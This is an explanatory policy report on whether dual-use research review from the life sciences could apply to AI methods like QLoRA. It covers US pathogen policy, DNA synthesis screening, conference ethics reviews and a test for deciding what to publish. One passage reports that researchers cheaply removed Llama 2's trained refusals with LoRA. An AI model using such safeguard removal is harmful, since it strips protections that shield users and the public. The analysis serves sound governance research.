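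Much less is public about the DURC policies. NIH told auditors that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between late 2017 and mid-2024, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). HHS told the White House which projects counted as DURC and what precautions they took, but did not publish the results. The FDA said it had never turned down a pathogen project because of its risks. In 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* had already described the available information about reviews as fragmentary and said this made it hard to learn from experience.

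*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of people at US research institutions, gives a rough idea of how common DURC is. Its figures for public and private institutions add up to 123 of 350 respondents, or 35%, who said their workplace did research they considered subject to the policy. The share was higher where the biosafety team was larger, perhaps because institutions with riskier research hire more biosafety staff, or because larger teams find more DURC.

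Blanket pauses have stopped far more work than case-by-case reviews. The 2014 pause affected 21 projects. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026, in Chinese) reports that another 40 stopped in 2025 after Trump's order.

These figures don't measure how much harm the reviews prevented. In the literature it examined, GAO found no outbreak or illness that had definitely come from this kind of research. One of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that COVID-19 had come from it, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. With so few known accidents and so much disagreement about the most important suspected one, nobody can compare the number of disasters with and without review.

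### Criticism from both sides

Critics who want tighter control say the reviews missed too much. The NSABB itself found that NIH sent few projects to the 2017 panel, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know (*NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*). ("Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger traits.) One reason may be that HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret it differently. The framework also applied only to HHS-funded research.

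Critics have also complained about secrecy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus but objected that the public would not get details of the risky research under review. But a detailed explanation of why an experiment is dangerous might help someone repeat it.

Other scientists say the rules deter valuable research and take too much time, according to *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. The clearest documented delay is that of the two bird flu projects, which waited four years, though the pause caused most of that delay, not the panel. About half of the 40 projects stopped in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen.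 These cases show that a broad order can stop a lot of harmless work, but they are weak evidence against reviewing individual proposals carefully.

Experts also disagree about how much society loses when risky gain-of-function research stops. Seven of the eight experts that GAO interviewed said this research had taught scientists something about pathogens. They split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Reviewers were supposed to weigh risks against benefits while experts disagreed about whether the main practical benefit existed.

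### The July 2026 policy

Officials missed the deadlines that Trump's May 2025 order set for new restrictions. That September, Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the new rules, told Reason (2025) that the delay was very disappointing. The White House approved a policy on July 20, 2026, and published it eight days later.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and drops its list of agents. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Second, it could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or large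 losses to farming. The seven outcomes closely follow a list that the NSABB drew up in 2007, so the main change is that they now apply to any agent.

Research that only might lead to such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can still receive money after review. The process has several steps:

1. Before applying for a grant, the lead scientist attests in writing whether the project falls into either class, and the institution certifies the application.
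2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering paying for potentially dangerous work, they add a full assessment and a plan to keep it from becoming prohibited research.
4. A single independent body for the whole government examines these and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The agency then decides.

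After work starts, scientists must keep checking whether their project meets the definition of prohibited research. If it does, they must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year. These audits would address a weakness of the earlier rules, under which a project that nobody flagged never reached a reviewer. An institution or scientist who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

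The policy prohibits work that poses a "substantial" risk and requires review of work that poses a "non-trivial" one, but it gives no numbers for either. Lipsitch said that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (*Science*, excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warned that stopping work in some of the broadly defined categories would hurt the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said that the US should invest in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

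The new review process has no track record yet. The independent body was due by mid-October and the agencies' detailed guidance by mid-November. ASPR says a federally funded research center will run the body, but lists no reviews under the new policy. Projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold until both the body and the guidance are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

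### The exemption for software

Under the same policy, purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Such research includes building models and software, and even using them to design new biological agents. An entity of concern is, roughly, a laboratory in a country the US government distrusts, or an institution or person abroad on one of its lists.

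If scientists at an American university used QLoRA to fine-tune a model that designs viral proteins, the policy would not prohibit the work. They would have to assess whether the result could be dangerous if they applied for a grant to make a virus from one of the designs. They could not use federal money if they planned to do the computing with a laboratory in a country of concern.

The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* also treated computational work leniently, placing it under voluntary guidance. Two administrations with different views on regulation have therefore chosen not to require review of such research. Critics of reviewing AI methods can fairly point out that a general fine-tuning library is much further from a pathogen than software for designing one is.

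Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, so the exemption doesn't show that officials think the software is safe. The exemption is also easier to justify in biology, because someone has to make a virus before it can infect anyone, and reviewers can examine that step. Using a fine-tuned image model to make fake nudes, or a fine-tuned language model to commit fraud, involves no comparable laboratory step.

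### The DURC categories applied to QLoRA

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, propose extending the "dual use research of concern" (DURC) framework from the life sciences to AI. They reinterpret each of the seven DURC categories of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for language models. For example, the question of whether an experiment lets a virus infect new hosts becomes whether lower costs let new kinds of people misuse a model. They cite cheap fine-tuning as a reason for concern.

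They apply the categories to models and to generative AI research in general. Applied to QLoRA alone, the categories give mixed results.

| Effect in biology | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version for AI | Does QLoRA fit? |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Better disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks | Only through the model and data someone chooses |
| Weaker immunity or vaccines | AI outpaces countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking | Partly, since people can use it to remove safeguards |
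| Resistance to treatment or detection | Behavior that is hard to predict, detect or control | Partly, since nobody monitors a model on a home computer |
| Easier spread | Disguised malicious code, and text produced too fast to control | Weakly, though small adapter files are easy to share |
| Wider range of hosts | Lower costs bring in more potential misusers | Yes |
| More susceptible population | Society comes to depend on AI output | Very indirectly |
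| New or recreated agent | New kinds of harm | Weakly, though fine-tuning can restore knowledge that developers filtered out |

The fifth category is the strongest match, but it is far too broad to trigger a review by itself. A cheaper graphics card, a clear tutorial and a faster download would all increase the number of potential misusers. The 2012 biology policy avoided this problem by also requiring that the research involve one of 15 dangerous agents, so a study of how a harmless virus changes hosts needed no DURC review. QLoRA works on nearly any model, so it has no equivalent of the agent. A rule could add a list of dangerous models, but a reviewer would then be judging the method by the models it works on.

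Grinbaum and Adomaitis hope the DURC label will make politicians and the public take the risks seriously, but they do not want to ban the research it covers. They recommend testing models for misuse, using better training data and adding hidden watermarks to AI text, none of which requires a review of fine-tuning methods. They concede that DURC rules can become bureaucratic. Earlier guidance asked scientists to imagine harms that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which few biologists could turn into a decision about an experiment.

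### Where biology and AI differ

Biology reviewers can control physical materials. In the US, a laboratory needs permission to hold the most dangerous pathogens, and inspectors can check its freezers and air filters. Many of the precautions reviewers order are also physical, and guard against a virus escaping by accident. A fine-tuning method such as QLoRA cannot infect anyone, so reviewing it could not have this benefit.

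Biology reviewers also have far fewer places to watch than reviewers of AI methods would. Fewer than 250 American organizations hold registrations for the most dangerous agents and toxins, while Hugging Face has 13 million users. Most of those users will never invent a method for modifying models, but many could.

Most of the US rules depend on grants. A university that ignores them can lose its federal money, and the 2026 policy makes institutions that receive such money check their privately funded life-science work too. The government can attach conditions to a grant more easily than it can forbid publication, so similar conditions on AI research would avoid some of the free-speech problems of a compulsory review. They might work for academic inventors such as those behind QLoRA. But LoRA came from Microsoft, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that the leading AI companies do not rely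 much on public money. Even in biology, the government says it would need new legislation to stop all privately funded work of this kind.

Timing is another problem. A biologist applies for a grant months before the experiment, which leaves time for a 90-day review. If a method like QLoRA were held back for a review that long, a rival could publish first.

How directly the work could cause harm may matter most. DURC is, by definition, work that someone could misapply directly. The H5N1 papers described specific mutations that helped the virus spread between mammals, while the QLoRA paper only explains how to save memory. A paper with a tested recipe for removing safeguards from current models would be much closer to the H5N1 case, and a biology-style reviewer would have something definite to assess.

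### Gene synthesis as a closer parallel

DNA synthesis resembles an enabling method more than flu research does. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer supplies, and the price has fallen from several dollars per letter around 2000 to under ten cents. Nearly all customers want it for ordinary research or medicine. A few might want the genes of a dangerous virus, and cheap synthesis lets them get those genes without a sample of the virus.

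Governments have concentrated on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and have not tried to review each improvement in DNA synthesis before its inventors publish it. A company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones, checks who the customer is, and refuses or reports suspicious requests. US guidance has recommended this since 2010, and many large companies do it voluntarily.

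Screening of DNA orders can fail. In a 2023 test, MIT researchers sent 38 companies disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 shipped the DNA. A customer can also split a gene into short pieces and order them from different sellers, much as someone might spread harmful training data over several accounts at a fine-tuning service.

In 2024 the White House issued a framework telling federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. It covers both synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. Screening was still not compulsory for all American sellers in June 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario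 Amodei of Anthropic and others asked Congress to require it, along with record-keeping. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, Nextgov reports.

A DNA synthesis company is much like a hosted fine-tuning service. Both sell a general-purpose product, see what each customer wants, and can refuse an order. This similarity is a reason to prefer screening customers to reviewing methods, but if only some sellers are required to screen, the customers they refuse can go to the others.

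Benchtop synthesizers are more like QLoRA on a home computer, because no supplier oversees the work. But a manufacturer still sells the synthesizer to a known buyer, and can build in screening, require an internet connection, and control the supply of chemicals or cartridges. The maintainers of an open-source library could add a similar check to their code, but any user could delete it.

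## Who would carry out a review, and by what test

Nobody has the job of reviewing AI methods before release, and most of the people who could do it would see a method too late. Someone with an idea for saving memory can test it on a rented GPU and post the paper and code within weeks.

### Who sees a method first

Inventors see a method before anyone else. If they work for a company, the managers who approve its publications usually also see the method before publication. A funder sees a proposal before the work begins, but the proposal may not describe the method that results. A grant for research on efficient training could lead to QLoRA, something quite different, or nothing.

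Conference reviewers often see a paper only after the public does. Full papers for NeurIPS 2023 were due on May 17. Dettmers and colleagues posted QLoRA online on May 23, and by the time NeurIPS accepted it in September, people had been using the code for four months. Government institutes and outside panels see only the work that someone sends them.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | First sight of a method | Power |
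|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors | Know the method best, but often not how people might misuse it | None | From the start | Can change, delay or withhold it |
| Conference | Strong on methods, with some ethics specialists | Fairly high | Often after it is online | Can refuse the paper, but not stop the preprint |
| University | Broad, but spread over many departments | Moderate, since it shares the credit | Before release, if staff have to report it | Can set rules for its own staff |
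| Funder | Can recruit whomever it needs | High | As a proposal, before the method exists | Can withhold money |
| Government AI institute | Strong on testing models | High, though ministers set its priorities | If someone sends it | Mostly advisory |
| Outside panel | Can match the question exactly | Depends on who picks the members | If someone sends it | Advisory |

Universities already have boards that review studies on human subjects, but they are poorly suited to this kind of review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote US guidance that boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many boards therefore decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects.

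A government institute such as the UK's AISI has staff who fine-tune models to see whether safeguards hold, so it could test a new method better than most universities. But it works mainly with companies that build models. A doctoral student with a new way to compress weights is not obliged to send the institute a draft, and might never think to.

### What authors write about their own methods

The cheapest arrangement is to have inventors assess their own work. NeurIPS tried this in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) collected the conference's 1,899 papers, read the statements in random order, and sorted their contents into themes. They stopped after 300 because further statements were adding little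 new.

Efficiency came up in 90 of the 300 statements (30%), usually as a technical advantage and sometimes as a way to save money or energy. In 17 (5.7%), authors said their work would "democratize" a technology by letting more people use it, which they mostly described as a benefit. One team with a method for training large models on volunteers' computers wrote that researchers could now work at a scale "currently available only to large corporations". Chan and colleagues would count such a method as a hazard. But a team that had made image generation easier to control warned that this would also help people with little skill to make deepfakes.

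Another team argued that its method was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved on existing ones. That may well have been true, but every team in a long series of improvements could make the same argument, even if the improvements together made misuse easier.

The 2020 statements are a weak test of what authors could do with more time and guidance. NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were nearly finished, and it told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Most statements were about 100 words long. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statements.

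In 2021 NeurIPS made impact statements optional and asked authors to concentrate on harms. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues) found statements in 768 papers, about a third of the total, and analyzed 231 of them. Authors mentioned malicious users in 14% of these, proposed a way to reduce a harm in 11%, and reported carrying one out in five statements (2%). Some authors wrote that their paper shared the risks of its whole subfield and added none of its own. Others left the problem to whoever used the method. Under the current NeurIPS checklist, authors who present a generic algorithm do not have to discuss harmful uses at all.

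Researchers applying to the EU's Horizon 2020 program filled in a checklist of ethics issues, and independent experts then reviewed the proposals under consideration for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 4,936 proposals that the experts cleared only conditionally. The applicants had listed 8,002 ethics issues in these proposals, while the experts listed 18,283. In the physical sciences and engineering, the experts listed more than three times as many as the applicants.

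These figures exaggerate the gap, because Buljan and colleagues left out the 42% of proposals that the experts cleared without conditions. Most of the issues concerned human subjects, personal data, safety, or work outside the EU, and a paper on quantization would raise none of these. The experts may also have been overcautious, and nobody checked which of their concerns turned out to matter. Still, the results suggest researchers on technical projects are especially likely to overlook problems an outsider would raise.

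### Ethics reviewers at a conference

NeurIPS also strengthened its outside review in 2021. Ethics reviewers commented on papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged, and the conference could now reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organizers called the process "educational, not prohibitive".

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. In 64 reviews, the reviewers asked authors to add material, and in only six to remove something. They asked authors to discuss a problem more often than to solve it. Authors who replied were always open to at least some of the suggestions, but the organizers checked for compliance only when acceptance was conditional. The sample may be missing the harshest cases, because reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, are not public.

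Two of the comments concern general methods. One ethics reviewer called a paper "very 'upstream'" and said that ethical concerns would come up more naturally in later, applied work, but that the paper should still have discussed possible uses. Another wrote that a paper's problems came entirely from its general topic, image generation, and not from the algorithm it proposed. Both comments are reasonable, and a reviewer could say the same of LoRA. But the people who later apply a method may never submit anything to a conference, and someone who trains an adapter on a classmate's photographs won't.

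### Review tied to funding at Stanford

Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford University wanted to reach researchers earlier and to include those who would never volunteer for a review. In 2020 they arranged for a large AI institute at the university to withhold grant money until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review.

Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two members of a faculty panel read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond. It can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision. Panelists have come from computer science, medicine, philosophy, history and other fields.

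In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked 16 teams for a response, including all six that had applied for large grants, and eventually supported every project. Twenty-three of the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their project. All 23 were willing to go through it again.

Those answers are probably biased in favor of the process. A third of the researchers did not reply, and a few participants had applied to this program partly because they liked the idea of the review. Nobody measured whether the review reduced the harm the projects caused.

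One case resembles a review of an enabling method. A team planned to build general models for interpreting satellite images and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. The team argued that the added risk was small because such governments could already collect the data to build their own. Panelists objected that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, and they suggested further precautions. They approved the project without requiring the team to respond.

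A university could extend this kind of review to methods by asking researchers to return for another review before they publish. The Stanford panel already planned to check projects once a year through their grant reports, but a team can invent and release a method in less than a year. As a condition on grants, the scheme also doesn't bind companies or hobbyists.

### The November 2026 cryptography panel

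The closest precedent for outsiders judging a technique rather than a model comes from cryptography. In November 2026, Anthropic had several new results from unreleased Claude models on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The most important was a new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

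The outside review began on November 16, when Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government, and Anthropic published the papers on November 30 (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Several of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 specialists who serve in a personal capacity. The panel went public only on the last weekend of November, amid online rumors that AI had broken widely used encryption (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). It released its findings on the same day as the papers, so readers had an expert opinion from the start.

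The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not threaten the standards in practice. Even against their smallest versions, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. But the new attack's disadvantage would shrink if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, and the panel expected someone to improve the attack soon. It advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards at the highest security level they could manage. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks, since a failed attack is evidence that a system is sound.

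The panel had two weeks, a clear question, and members who had spent years on the subject. ML-KEM is a published standard with fixed settings, so the members, who used AI models to help, could estimate how many operations the attack would need and compare that with older attacks. A panel on QLoRA could have included equally good specialists, but it would have had no standard for how much cheaper fine-tuning can get before it becomes dangerous.

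The panel's power was also limited. Anthropic decided who received the drafts, and neither Otto nor the panel mentions any right to delay the papers. These limits matter more when an inventor doesn't want advice than when a company does.

A few days later, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods. Delay is clearly useful here because it gives organizations time to switch to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. But without the methods, independent researchers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are.

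### A test for deciding what to publish

Any of these reviewers would need criteria. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out factors that determine whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. Turned into questions about an enabling method, they come to roughly this:

1. Would people who want to misuse the method get it anyway, by inventing it or from each other?
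2. Could they understand it and put it to use, and what else would they need?
3. Would defenders learn something from it that they did not already know?
4. Does a good defense exist, and would more people work on one after publication?
5. How hard would it be to get that defense to everyone who needs it?

A reviewer has to ask about a paper, its code, a trained model and an easy-to-use tool separately, because the answers can differ. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. Releasing code widens that zone to include people with less skill.

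The last two questions are why Shevlane and Dafoe distrust comparisons with software security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders. A company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. But many misuses of AI exploit ordinary human habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases. They don't count the other benefits of open research, so a reviewer would have to weigh those as well.

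Their most debatable advice is that a reviewer should ignore the possibility that another research group will soon publish the same thing, and should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. This makes sense if most groups follow the rule. But a reviewer who followed it alone would sometimes hold back a method that another group published the same week, which would penalize the team without protecting anyone.

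### QLoRA under the test in May 2023

Suppose Dettmers and colleagues had sent QLoRA to a reviewer in early May 2023, a few weeks before they posted it.

| Question | What the reviewer could have found out | Case for holding it back |
|---|---|---|
| Would misusers get it anyway? | LoRA was nearly two years old, and hobbyists had posted code in April for training adapters on a 4-bit LLaMA | Weaker |
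| Could they use it? | Yes, with modest skill, since the release would include working code and run on one graphics card | Stronger |
| What else would they need? | A capable model, suitable data and a plan | Weaker |
| Would defenders learn from it? | Researchers with small budgets could study much larger models, and developers would learn how cheap modification had become | Weaker |
| Does a defense exist, and could it spread? | Not for weights that people already had, though developers could change later models | Stronger, but a delay would achieve little |

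Fairly few people needed QLoRA to fine-tune a large model. They owned a good graphics card and could run a script, but could not write low-level GPU code and would not rent a server, because of the cost or for fear of leaving a record.

The reviewer would probably have approved publication, and could reasonably have required a warning to developers of open-weight models a few weeks beforehand. Asking for an experiment on safeguards would have achieved less, because LLaMA had no trained refusals to remove.

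That changed in July, when Meta published Llama 2 with chat versions that it had trained to refuse harmful requests. In October Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported that they had removed most of those refusals, even from the 70-billion-parameter version, using LoRA on a quantized model with one GPU and less than $200 per model. A reviewer in May could have guessed that something like this would happen, but not known how soon or how cheaply.

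The reviewer also could not have known that researchers at NAVER would post a similar method on the same day as QLoRA, or how capable open-weight models would be three years later. The effect on image generators would have been even harder to predict, because QLoRA was about language models. The Flux image generator, which people have since adapted to depict real women, came out 15 months later. At 16 bits, Flux's weights alone fill a 24 GB gaming card, so people who train adapters for it at home generally store the weights with fewer bits, as QLoRA does.

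Shevlane and Dafoe anticipate this problem. They advise reviewers to consider the whole family of methods a paper may lead to, and they give the example of image-generation research that later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornography. Judged that way, QLoRA looks more worrying, because it belongs to a family that lets people modify large models at home. But the rest of the family was already public. To stop the family, someone would have had to withhold LoRA in 2021, when there were few open-weight models worth misusing and even less evidence for judging the risk.

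### Five dangerous methods in 10,000

Even a good reviewer would raise many false alarms, because seriously dangerous methods are probably rare. As an invented example, suppose researchers publish 10,000 methods a year and five are of real concern. If a reviewer catches 80% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the result is four correct flags and about 500 false alarms.

real concerns flagged = 0.80 × 5 = 4

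false alarms = 0.05 × 9,995 ≈ 500

share of flags that are right = 4 / 504 ≈ 0.8%

The reviewer flags about 504 methods, is right about four of them, and misses one. If a full assessment took an expert two weeks, the flagged methods would keep more than 20 people busy all year. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer could flag only about one in every 2,500 harmless methods.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many methods are dangerous. With 50 instead of five, it would be about 7%. The example may overstate reviewers' accuracy, given how much a reviewer of QLoRA could not have known. The 5% false-alarm rate is at least plausible. About 265 papers received ethics reviews at NeurIPS 2021, or roughly 3% of submissions. The Stanford panel, which looked much more closely, asked for a response from 39% of its applicants.

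### Narrower triggers and lighter screening

Reviewing only methods that meet a narrow condition could reduce false alarms. For example, a rule might cover only papers that show how to remove safeguards from a published model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 methods a year meet the condition, including three of the five dangerous ones.

Another way is to screen every method quickly and give only the flagged ones a full review. Suppose the quick screening and the full review are each as accurate as the reviewer in the first example.

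| Scheme | Methods flagged at the end | Real concerns among them | Real concerns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review of everything | 504 | 4 | 1 |
| Quick screening, then full review | 28 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Narrow condition, then one review | 12 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

*Averages, from invented numbers.*

The narrow condition saves the most work but misses general methods. QLoRA would not have met it, because the paper contains no experiment on removing refusals. A condition based on resource savings would have caught QLoRA, but inventors could argue about the baseline. QLoRA cut memory use sixteenfold compared with full fine-tuning but less than threefold compared with LoRA, so a rule covering any tenfold saving would apply only if full fine-tuning were the baseline.

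Two-step screening would work less well in practice than in the table. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but both would read the same paper and know equally little about future models. If the first reviewer missed a danger that nobody could yet foresee, the paper would never reach the second. A questionnaire for inventors would be the cheapest first step, but the NeurIPS statements suggest that many inventors would describe wider access only as a benefit.

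False alarms also matter less if a flag has mild consequences. Holding 500 harmless methods for 90 days each would delay a lot of useful research, whereas sending 500 drafts in confidence to the main developers of open-weight models would barely burden inventors. The developers might stop reading the drafts after so many false alarms, however. Sharing drafts would not stop anyone from publishing either, so it would help only if the developers could do something useful with the warning.

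Reviewers could instead wait until a maintainer proposes adding a method to a major library such as PEFT. Far fewer methods are added to these libraries than are published in papers, and people without much skill can start using a method once it is added. By the time of the proposal, reviewers would also have some evidence of how people were using the method. But the paper and the original code would already be public, and the review would miss methods that spread through hobbyists' own code.
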